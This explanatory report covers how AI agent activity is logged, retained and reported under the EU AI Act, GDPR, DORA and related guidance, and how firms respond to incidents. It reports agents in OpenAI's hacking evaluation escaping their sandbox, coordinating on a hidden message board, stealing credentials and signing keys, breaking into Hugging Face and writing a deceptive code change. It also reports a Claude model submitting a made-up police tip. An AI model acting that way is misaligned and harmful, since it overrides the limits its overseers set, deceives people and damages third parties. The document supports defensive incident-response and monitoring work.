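| Build logging into the system | 12 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Keep the logs | 19 (providers), 26(6) (deployers) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Report serious incidents | 73 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The first two rows come from the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 73 is not in the postponed part of the Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives the original date. However, the postponed part includes the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so an authority would probably struggle to enforce Article 73 confidently before those rules apply.

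A provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying it without meeting the new requirements, including the logging rules, until it significantly changes the system's design. The regulation's explanatory text leaves open whether replacing an agent's underlying model counts as such a change.

### Creating records

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the log must capture events relevant to three purposes:

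- Identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which somebody has substantially modified it
- Helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market
- Helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

The article lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. With no such list for agents, the provider of a recruitment agent has to decide for itself whether the three purposes require a record of who gave the instruction, which credential the agent used or what it tried before it succeeded.

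Financial firms face more detailed rules whether or not they use AI. Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which sets technical rules under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), requires banks, insurers and similar companies to log events concerning access control, identity management, system changes and network traffic. New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies (23 NYCRR 500) requires audit trails designed to detect and respond to events that could seriously harm a company's operations. An agent that moves customers' money in New York could fall under this regulation even though the text was not written for agents.

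Under the data minimisation principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a firm may record only the personal data necessary for a stated purpose. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so a provider can't use Article 12 to justify storing every prompt. If an agent is not high-risk, the firm can't rely on Article 12 at all. It has to justify the log by another purpose, such as security, and choose a redaction method that suits that purpose.

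### Keeping records

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces Article 19, which requires providers to keep a high-risk system's logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls, and other laws can change the period. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

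Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough to protect the people an agent affects. If a recruitment agent rejected an applicant on 10 January and the firm deleted the log on 10 July, the log would be gone by the time the applicant complained in September. The firm would have met the six-month minimum, but it might have trouble showing that the period was appropriate for a system that selects employees.

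New York's regulation sets longer periods. Companies must keep security audit trails for at least three years, and the records needed to reconstruct material financial transactions for at least five. The GDPR, by contrast, bars firms from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. A firm can reconcile the two by setting a separate period for each field. For example, it might keep the recipient, credential and approval for three years but delete the text of requests after six months unless an investigation needs it.

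Deployers also need records of how they supervise their AI systems. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that firms often point to an organisational chart as proof that somebody oversees a high-risk system. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what that person may decide, when they should step in and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Most of this information never passes through an agent's harness, so somebody has to record it separately.

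### Protecting records

Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) do not require logs to be tamper-evident. A provider could keep six months of entries in an editable file and still comply with the wording of those articles, although other parts of the Act might require better security.

The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk for personal data, including any in a trace. DORA's technical rules are more specific. A financial firm must protect its logs against tampering, deletion and unauthorised access, have a way to detect when a logging system fails, and synchronise its clocks. The last two requirements help investigators because a failed logging system leaves no entries to inspect, and entries are hard to match by time if two clocks disagree.

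The binding rules are therefore uneven. They may require better-protected logs for a bank's document agent than for a retailer's recruitment agent, although the recruitment agent could do more harm to individuals.

### Reporting from records

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- A death or serious harm to somebody's health
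- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- A breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- Serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the authorities as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It must do so within 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

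The provider must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. Changing an agent's standing instructions or clearing its memory could have that effect. Copying the full configuration would preserve some of the evidence, but the provider would still have to tell the authorities.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's draft guidance treats a provider as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours. A deployer that relies on the provider to store its logs could then have to write the report without them.

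Other reporting duties apply whether or not an AI system was involved:

| Rule | Who reports | What they need to know | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Whether the system caused a serious incident, or probably did | 15 days after awareness; 10 or 2 days in the cases above |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | What happened, roughly how many people and records it affected, the likely consequences and the response | 72 hours after awareness, where feasible |
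| NIS2, Article 23 | Essential and important organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health | First, whether they suspect a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected; next, severity and impact; finally, the likely root cause | 24 hours after awareness; 72 hours after awareness; one month after the second report |
| DORA, Article 19 | Financial firms | Whether an incident is major; then its impact and status; finally, its root cause | 4 hours after classifying it as major and within 24 hours of awareness; 72 hours after the first report; one month after the second |
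| New York, 23 NYCRR 500.17 | Financial companies that the state regulates | Whether a reportable cybersecurity incident has occurred | 72 hours after determining that it has |

Each member state puts NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, into its own law, so firms also need to check the national version. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's breach-reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to authorities only for breaches likely to create a high risk.

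One incident can trigger several of these duties. According to RSM, an accounting and consulting firm, some industries that already report incidents under DORA, NIS2 or medical device rules have to report only fundamental rights matters under the AI Act. Even so, a hospital could have to send reports about the same agent to more than one authority, each with its own deadline.

Suppose the attachment emailed to press@example.net contained a client's personal data and the firm is subject to the GDPR. The client complains at 09:00 on Monday 9 March, and the firm confirms the disclosure at once. The firm then has until 09:00 on Thursday to notify the privacy authority, unless the disclosure is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Article 73 doesn't apply because the document agent is not high-risk. A single misdirected email would probably be too small to report under NIS2 or DORA.

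The firm has to estimate how many people the disclosure affected, and somebody has to open the attachment to do that because its fingerprint isn't enough. The trace identifies which file to open and shows whether the agent sent it to anyone else. The GDPR allows the firm to supply information in stages, so it doesn't need to settle before Thursday whether Alvarez or the agent's owner was at fault.

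### What the guidance asks firms to record

The July 2026 draft of AIMS, the IETF's identity model for agents, gives more specific guidance. It lists seven things that every audit event must record. The table below uses the fields from the IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), with invented entries for the March email.

| Minimum field | Email of 6 March |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | `doc-agent` |
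| Delegated subject (the user or system the agent acts for), if there is one | `user:alvarez` |
| Resource or tool | Mail service |
| Action requested and authorization decision | Send email; allowed |
| Time and correlation identifier | 15:40; `tx-23` |
| Any security or risk assessment that influenced the decision | Normal |
| Any remediation or revocation, and its cause | None |

These fields include the user and the agent, which many existing logs do not. But the list leaves out the action's arguments, such as the recipient, so the entry would look almost the same if the agent had emailed the outside lawyer. A firm could therefore follow the draft exactly and still be unable to apply P-7.

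The draft also requires tamper-evident records. It lets each firm decide the retention period, the format of its policies and the criteria for compliance. Its "MUST" applies only to those who choose to implement the draft and creates no legal duty.

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of major risks released in December 2025, fills part of the gap. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers. The list's entry on tool misuse, ASI02, recommends that firms log the arguments that AIMS omits, according to Zhao and colleagues. Another entry, ASI03, covers agents that misuse identities and privileges. The list is finished guidance and AIMS is still a draft, but neither is binding.

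NIST's draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (NIST AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides templates for describing datasets and models. It leaves whole AI systems to future work because documentation practices for them are less mature. The templates therefore have no defined place for an agent's approval step or the rules that decide which actions go ahead. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that many of the most serious risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

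The other draft, NIST AI 200-2, covers evaluation. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) invited comments on it until 6 October 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes its four-stage method for designing an assessment to suit an organisation's goals. Before deploying an agent, a firm could use the method to test whether it follows instructions, but the results would not show what the agent did once deployed.

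Singapore organised a meeting of researchers, companies and government bodies in May 2026. The resulting consensus sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, one of which is auditability. Under this principle, authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it runs and afterwards. Developers should log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. They should also let users inspect what an agent did for them. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the records consistent.

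Article 12 requires automatic recording but does not mention tampering. The consensus view that regulators are converging on automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive audit trails therefore overstates what the article requires.

| Guidance | Status | Action arguments | User's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS | IETF draft; not binding | Omitted from the minimum fields | Included when the agent acts for a user |
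| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Published; voluntary | Included under ASI02 | Identity misuse is a separate risk, ASI03 |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Draft; voluntary | Outside its scope (datasets and models) | Outside its scope |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Draft; voluntary | Concerns evaluations rather than operating logs | Concerns evaluations rather than operating logs |
| Singapore's 2026 consensus | Published; voluntary | Included as tool parameters | A separate principle covers traceable identity |

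Formal standards for AI system logging were not yet final in September 2026. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

### How long model suppliers keep their copies

The company that supplies a firm's model may have a copy of everything the agent sent and received, but often not for long. In 2025, OpenAI kept the logs it used to detect abuse for up to 30 days by default, according to its developer documentation. Anthropic's Claude Code deleted session files from the user's own machine after 30 days by default, according to its documentation. Suppliers change these terms and apply different ones to different products, so a firm should check its current contract and settings.

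Thirty days is much shorter than the AI Act's six months. When the firm's compliance officer reviews March on 15 April, a supplier with a 30-day limit would already have deleted everything from before 16 March, including the model calls behind the email to the press. Suppliers choose these periods for their own purposes, such as detecting abuse, and usually not for customers' audits.

Some business customers negotiate zero retention, under which the supplier doesn't store prompts and responses once it has answered a request. This protects confidential material, but it leaves the customer with the only copy, if there is one:

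| | Harness records prompts and responses | Harness leaves them out |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier keeps them for 30 days | Both have a copy until 5 April, then only the firm | Only the supplier has a copy, until 5 April |
| Supplier keeps nothing | Only the firm has a copy | Nobody has a copy, except perhaps in a session file on a laptop |

A firm can easily end up in the bottom right cell by accident. If it negotiates zero retention and keeps the default export settings of Codex or Claude Code, which omit prompts, it could lose the text entirely, even though each decision looked sensible for privacy.

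Zero retention also means the supplier keeps no copy to serve as an independent record, so the firm needs another source for its second record, such as a gateway between the harness and the model.

A zero-retention contract doesn't extend any reporting deadline, including the GDPR's 72 hours. Deployers of high-risk systems will also still have to keep the logs they control for six months. Before signing, a firm should ask which data the supplier keeps despite the zero-retention term, such as material that its abuse filters flag. If the supplier keeps any, the firm should ask how to get a copy and whether the supplier can pause deletion during an investigation.

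### Should the law list the fields?

Some people think that a general duty to keep logs is enough. Article 12 lists the purposes logs must serve instead of the fields they must contain, so the same wording can cover a medical device and a recruitment agent. Those purposes already imply a good deal of detail, because a provider can't monitor a recruitment agent without recording what it did. A fixed list of fields could also become outdated quickly and encourage firms to record only what is on it. Each compulsory field may add personal data and costs, which are harder for small firms to bear. The EU recently moved towards flexibility in a related area when it dropped plans for a compulsory template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale and asked the Commission to publish a voluntary one by September 2027.

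Supporters of specific fields reply that firms can satisfy a general duty with records that answer none of an investigator's questions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and a high-risk system work together, the usual log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough even for Article 12. The paper attributes many serious failures to confusion about who was doing what, or to supervision that nobody carried out, and proposes a minimum record of interactions between people and the system. A draft on audit architecture submitted to the IETF finds that existing mechanisms often record isolated events without consistently showing delegation, the user's intent or changes in permission. Zhao and colleagues add that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them.

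Article 12 of the EU AI Act already lists what logs must record for remote biometric identification, which weakens the argument that a legal list is impractical. That list has only four items, and none specifies a file format. A similarly short list would work for agents: the user, the agent, the credential's identifier, the action with its arguments, any approval and the result. It should apply only to actions with effects outside the agent, such as payments and external emails, which would keep most of an employee's conversation out of the compulsory record.

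Such a list probably belongs in a technical standard, which is easier to revise than a law. But a standard written for the AI Act would mainly affect high-risk systems, and the document agent is not one. For ordinary workplace agents, it may be quickest to put the requirements in the purchase contract. A customer can refuse to buy an agent unless its log includes the recipient of every email it sends.

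## Using the evidence in incident response

A log that includes every recipient helps only if somebody reads it and can act on it. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3, 2025), a widely used guide, organizes incident response under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Most of the preparation falls under Govern, Identify and Protect, and the lessons from each incident feed back into all six.

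NIST wrote the guide for security incidents in general, but it applies to agents too. The table below divides detection and response into seven stages.

| Stage | Evidence needed | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | An alert, a complaint, or two records that disagree | Whether to open an investigation |
| Triage | The request, tool calls, approvals and results | Whether the activity is expected, a mistake or a threat |
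| Preserve and contain | The agent's running state, its files and its active credentials | What to copy, what to cut off, and in what order |
| Scope | Every session, token and service connected to the activity | What to repair, and who else might be affected |
| Attribute | Details that appear in separately kept records | Which agent, person or organisation was behind it |
| Notify | The people and data affected, with times | Whom to tell, and what to tell them |
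| Review | The full timeline, including the responders' own decisions | What to change |

The stages overlap in practice. Responders may have to contain an agent before they know what it did, and a late discovery can send them back to an earlier stage.

### The Hugging Face case in outline

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran the ExploitGym hacking test on an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents. The agents got around both limits through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and also used it as an improvised message board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents took part in the main board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

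The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on the incident and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert reveals unusual scanning inside the research network; the evaluation continues | |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over Artifactory, and begin to rebuild it | |
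| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | |
| 11 to 13 July | The evaluations are still running | Agents break into production systems |
| 16 July | | The company discloses an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent system |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data | |
| 19 July | A new alert leads responders to stop ExploitGym | |
| 20 July | Responders connect their own incident with Hugging Face's | The company confirms matching details |
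| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | |

### Detect

An alert indicates only that something may need attention. Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security alerts, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion, which took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its earlier alerting was slower.

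OpenAI's three alerts were about scanning on its own network, a package service that had stopped working, and unusual requests connected with that service's accounts. None concerned Hugging Face. Meanwhile, the best evidence of what the agents were doing was in their reasoning and on the message board, where they were writing about the attack. Nobody was watching these records closely enough. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of some agents, but it had concentrated more on employees' coding agents than on research workloads.

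Comparing records routinely can also expose problems early. If the firm had checked the mail gateway's log against the grant log every night, it would have found the email to press@example.net within hours. The comparison would produce some false alarms, for example when a grant reached the log late.

### Triage

When endpoint software flags something unusual in Codex, OpenAI's AI triage agent uses the Codex logs to help the security team distinguish between expected behaviour, harmless mistakes and real threats.

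Suppose the endpoint software reports that Codex tried to upload a file to an unfamiliar website. The same alert could lead to three different decisions:

| What the Codex logs contain | Likely explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The employee asked for the upload and approved the website | Expected behaviour | Close the alert |
| The employee asked for an upload to a test server; Codex chose the wrong address and the network proxy blocked it | Harmless mistake | Correct the configuration and tell the employee |
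| Nobody asked for an upload; Codex had just opened a file that contained an instruction to send data there | Possible attack | Contain the agent and escalate |

The network record is especially useful for deciding whether to escalate an alert. OpenAI's policy lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, so the record of an upload to a new website should show an approval or a block. If it shows neither, the agent may have used a route the proxy doesn't cover, and the team should escalate the alert even if the request looks innocent.

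OpenAI has not published figures on how often its triage agent is right. Wijk and colleagues used analysis agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and these often adopted the point of view of the agent under review. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a misleading description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A triage agent with the same weakness could mark an attack as a harmless mistake. It should at least cite the log entries behind its conclusion so that a person can check them quickly.

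On 27 June the responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. Despite this good evidence, the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation.

OpenAI does not explain that advice. One plausible reason is that an agent in a hacking test is supposed to hack, so almost any alert about it can look like expected behaviour. The responders therefore needed to ask whether the agents had stayed inside the test, and the evidence already showed that they had not.

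In late May, another team at OpenAI had seen an agent use an earlier message board and agents reach the internet when they should not have. Even after responders found the takeover of Artifactory on 5 July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand how important the message board was. If each team had recorded what it saw in a shared incident log, the 27 June alert might have looked like part of a pattern. A triage record should include the reason for leaving an agent running, so that the next responder can reconsider the decision when new evidence arrives.

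### Preserve the agent's state before shutting it down

Shutting down an agent can destroy evidence that no log contains:

- **Its current context.** This may include a compaction summary that the firm has not saved anywhere else.
- **Its saved memory.** An agent may store instructions for later sessions. If a responder clears them to make the agent safe, the cause of the incident may disappear too.
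- **Unfinished work.** Sub-agents, scheduled jobs and commands may still be running.
- **The sandbox.** Temporary files and downloaded material often disappear with it.

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the transcripts they received lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because of container resets. A reset returned an agent's sandbox and memory to an earlier state and removed recent activity from the transcript, but the agent's messages to others stayed on the board. Investigators could therefore have a message without any record of the step in which the agent wrote it.

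Pausing an agent is usually better than ending its session. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, responders can suspend the machine and copy its memory and disk. They should then copy the harness's log, the session files and any records that other systems will soon delete. NIST's guide also calls on responders to preserve the integrity and origin of this evidence and to record their own actions. Recording a cryptographic hash of each copy, when it was made and who made it would meet the basic requirements.

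The copies may contain working passwords and tokens, so they need the same protection as a sealed original trace. Responders should not leave them in a shared folder or attach them to an incident ticket.

### When revocation comes first

Preserving evidence takes time, and responders may not have enough if the agent is still doing damage. They should revoke access first when the agent, or anyone who has its credentials, could do something the firm can't undo.

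| Situation | First step | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is sending confidential files or moving money | Revoke its credentials or block the route | Pause the agent and copy its state |
| Somebody outside the firm has the agent's key | Revoke the key and note the time | Search for every recorded use of it |
| The agent can delete its own records | Cut the machine off from the network and suspend it | Copy the memory and disk from outside |
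| The agent has finished and its token has expired | Copy its state and logs | Shut it down |

Revoking a credential usually destroys little evidence, because the authorization server keeps a record of the credential. Deleting the account is riskier, since its settings and history may disappear. Responders should disable an account first and delete it only after copying what they need.

For the email of 6 March, a responder could first block the document agent's outgoing mail at the gateway, since nobody can reliably recall a sent email. The responder could then pause the agent, copy its context and memory, and revoke its remaining tokens. If the memory contained an old instruction to copy the press on every statement, this order would stop further emails without losing the instruction that explains the first one.

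OpenAI did much of this well on 5 July, when responders took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. But the evaluations resumed on 7 July, and early on 8 July agents reached the internet again. The responders had closed some of the routes that the agents had used, but the agents found new ones.

Revoking known credentials was also not enough on 19 July, when agents running another internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage. They used these keys to issue themselves new administrator credentials. Responders therefore have to replace any exposed key that can create credentials, as well as the credentials themselves, and remove copies of stolen secrets from places that other agents can read.

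The events of 19 July show what agents can do if they are left running while responders investigate. According to OpenAI's timeline, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began to stop the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 secrets from a storage service and created an administrator account. The responders only later connected the alert to ExploitGym, so they may not have known at first which runs to stop. This is a good reason for security teams to be able to pause a whole class of agents at once. Pausing an internal test for an afternoon is far less disruptive than pausing a system that customers depend on.

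### Scope

Once the immediate danger is under control, responders need to find everything else the agent touched. They can start by searching for every token it used. The findings determine which systems to rebuild, which keys to replace and which outsiders to warn.

Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives a later total of roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days, almost five a minute. Hugging Face used AI agents to build a timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

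Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with models from commercial providers. This required submitting the attacker's commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

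Wijk and colleagues had the same problem at OpenAI until the company gave them versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity filters. Few firms will be able to get such an exception during an incident, so a firm should choose an analysis model in advance and test it on realistic attack logs. If it can't run a capable model itself, it could ask its provider before an incident how responders can get approval.

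OpenAI's search found affected parties that a search limited to Hugging Face would have missed. Agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also used an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, to store files, and had broken into an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal. Modal confirmed that its own platform remained secure.

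The search for related models took longer. By 23 July OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down all workloads in the research model's family, but on 29 July the company found and stopped another version that had little traffic. An inventory of agents should list test versions and copies as well as the products people use every day.

### Checking that a search found everything

A search can miss relevant sessions without producing an error. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one such failure. Anthropic first had AI agents search for evaluations in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. Its scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, staff found a group of transcripts that the original search had missed, including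 a fourth case, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The new search found the same four cases and no others that were as serious. Finding the known cases again is a useful test, because a search that missed them would probably miss similar ones, but it does not show how well the search finds other kinds of behaviour.

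Wijk and colleagues also began with an incomplete set of transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. To check the coverage, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent action behind each one. They concluded that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant board activity, although the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it.

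Any firm can check an agent's traces against a separate log. For example, a responder could pick 100 of the agent's emails from the mail gateway's log and look for each one in the traces. If eight were missing, the responder would know that a search of the traces alone was likely to miss others. The check would be less informative if the gateway's log also had gaps.

### Attribute

On 16 July, Hugging Face knew a great deal about what the attacker had done, but did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI had records of its own agents, but did not yet know that they had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face only as a customer concerned about its data.

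The connection came from files that OpenAI's responders preserved from the Organization 1 account. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in those files and asked the company to replace them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials.

Three details then matched:

- Hugging Face had replaced two of the same credentials during its own response.
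- The hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory service appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- The same Organization 1 account appeared in both investigations.

The credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. The hostname and the shared account made a coincidence much less likely. The records from OpenAI's agents could then establish in detail which runs had taken part.

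| Question | Hugging Face's records alone | OpenAI's records alone |
|---|---|---|
| What happened on Hugging Face's systems? | Largely yes | Only in part |
| Which models were involved? | No | Yes, once staff knew which runs to examine |
| What task had the agents received? | No | Yes |
| Which credentials had Hugging Face already replaced? | Yes | No |
| Were the two companies investigating the same incident? | No | No |

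Hugging Face's disclosure did not list hostnames or outside accounts, so OpenAI could not search its logs for them. Publishing such details can reveal to an attacker what the defenders know, and may wrongly cast suspicion on a company whose server somebody else has taken over. But Hugging Face could have shared them privately with companies whose names appeared in its logs, which might have led to the match sooner. It is not clear when Hugging Face's investigators first noticed OpenAI's hostname.

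For the same reason, responders should copy an attacker's files from an outside account before deleting them. OpenAI arranged to preserve the Organization 1 files and then remove them from public view. If it had only removed them, it might have stopped people from downloading the files but lost the evidence that connected the two incidents.

### Notify

Responders need to know whose data or systems an agent affected, when, and what those people can do to protect themselves. They don't need a complete explanation before disclosing an incident. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion while it was still working out whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data. It told users to replace their access tokens and said it would contact affected parties directly. It had also informed law enforcement.

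An early warning can also bring in evidence. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to get some credentials replaced, the reply helped identify the attacker. A notice should therefore name a contact and include a few details the recipient can search for, such as times, account names and credential fingerprints. A firm should send sensitive details through a private channel and never send a working password or token.

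The public learned about the case in stages. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) notes that Hugging Face released a detailed timeline on 28 July, when OpenAI had not yet explained how its agents escaped. OpenAI gave its own timeline at a security conference in early August. Publishing in stages lets people protect themselves sooner, provided each new account states which earlier facts have changed.

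### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Anthropic's experience in the autumn of 2026 shows how long a less dramatic incident can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- Using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- Submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- Getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
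- Using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged the real-world effects to be minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the four cases of unauthorised access.

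One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip in which it claimed to recall someone matching the description near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the page contained no description of the killer.

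Claude's instructions prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and any destructive submission, but they did not rule out submitting forms. An investigator can establish this only from the instructions in force during the run. Without them, the investigator could easily conclude that the model had broken a direct order, when the people who wrote the instructions had left a gap. The model still made up a claim without being asked to.

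According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on Wednesday 7 October, two days before its report. They then found it in the records of the website, which had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to detect and report the tip. The delay was actually 81 days, counting from the tip on 18 July.

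The website kept the submitted tip throughout the delay, but the tip was written as if by a person, so the police had no reason to connect it with an AI company. Anthropic was much better placed to find the tip, because it controlled the test and could have checked for submitted forms. The spam filter prevented a worse outcome, but no company should rely on the recipient to prevent one.

| | Hugging Face intrusion | Philadelphia tip |
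|---|---|---|
| Could the recipient see that something was wrong? | Yes, it detected an intrusion | Only in part: the site marked the tip as spam |
| Could the recipient identify the source alone? | No | No |
| How did the two sides connect their records? | Matching credentials, a hostname and an account | Anthropic told the police, who found the tip |
| Time from the action to the connection | Nine days from the first break-in | 81 days |

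Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test or unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier could have helped with several of the earlier incidents, but it might not have caught the police tip, since that test deliberately gave Claude access to websites. A rule requiring approval before an agent submits a form to a real organisation would address that case more directly.

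### Review and OpenAI's changes

A review should examine the responders' decisions as closely as the agent's actions. In the Hugging Face case, staff understood much of the activity on 27 June and still let it continue, so better logging alone would not have fixed the response. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a response sooner.

Its best-known change concerns the written reasoning of its agents. Automated monitors now examine reasoning and actions for signs such as cheating, deception and attempts to get around security. OpenAI has extended these monitors to research training and evaluations, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It has set two limits of 30 minutes:

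- **Notification:** the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor raises a concern. This is a goal.
- **Decision:** the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The decision limit changes what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June the evaluation continued unless somebody made a case for stopping it. Under the new rule, it would stop unless somebody established that the alert was false. The scanning on 27 June was real, so staff could not honestly have called the alert false, even if they thought the activity was harmless.

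However, the rule works only if the alert is rated severe enough to page somebody. OpenAI is still developing its severity triggers, which will cover attempts to cross a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and attempts to get around another organisation's security. Each severity level will have a specified response. The message board alone would seem to count as unauthorised coordination.

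OpenAI also plans to specify who may make the most important decisions during an incident:

| Decision | Why it needs a named person or team |
|---|---|
| Pause or end the activity | On-call staff might hesitate to stop an expensive test |
| Isolate a system or impose other containment | Other teams might rely on the system |
| Coordinate notices to affected parties | Security staff might wait for lawyers or managers |
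| Approve a restart | The team that runs the tests has a reason to restart early |

The decisions come from OpenAI's plan, and the reasons are the difficulties each decision is likely to raise. The right to approve a restart could have mattered most in July, because the evaluations resumed only two days after responders found an administrator-level takeover. OpenAI has not yet said which person or team will hold each right. It is building tools to stop evaluations by workload, agent type or task, and to end them automatically if nobody answers a page.

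OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this judgement after studying the incident in detail. An independent test in October was less encouraging. A METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring, and METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities.

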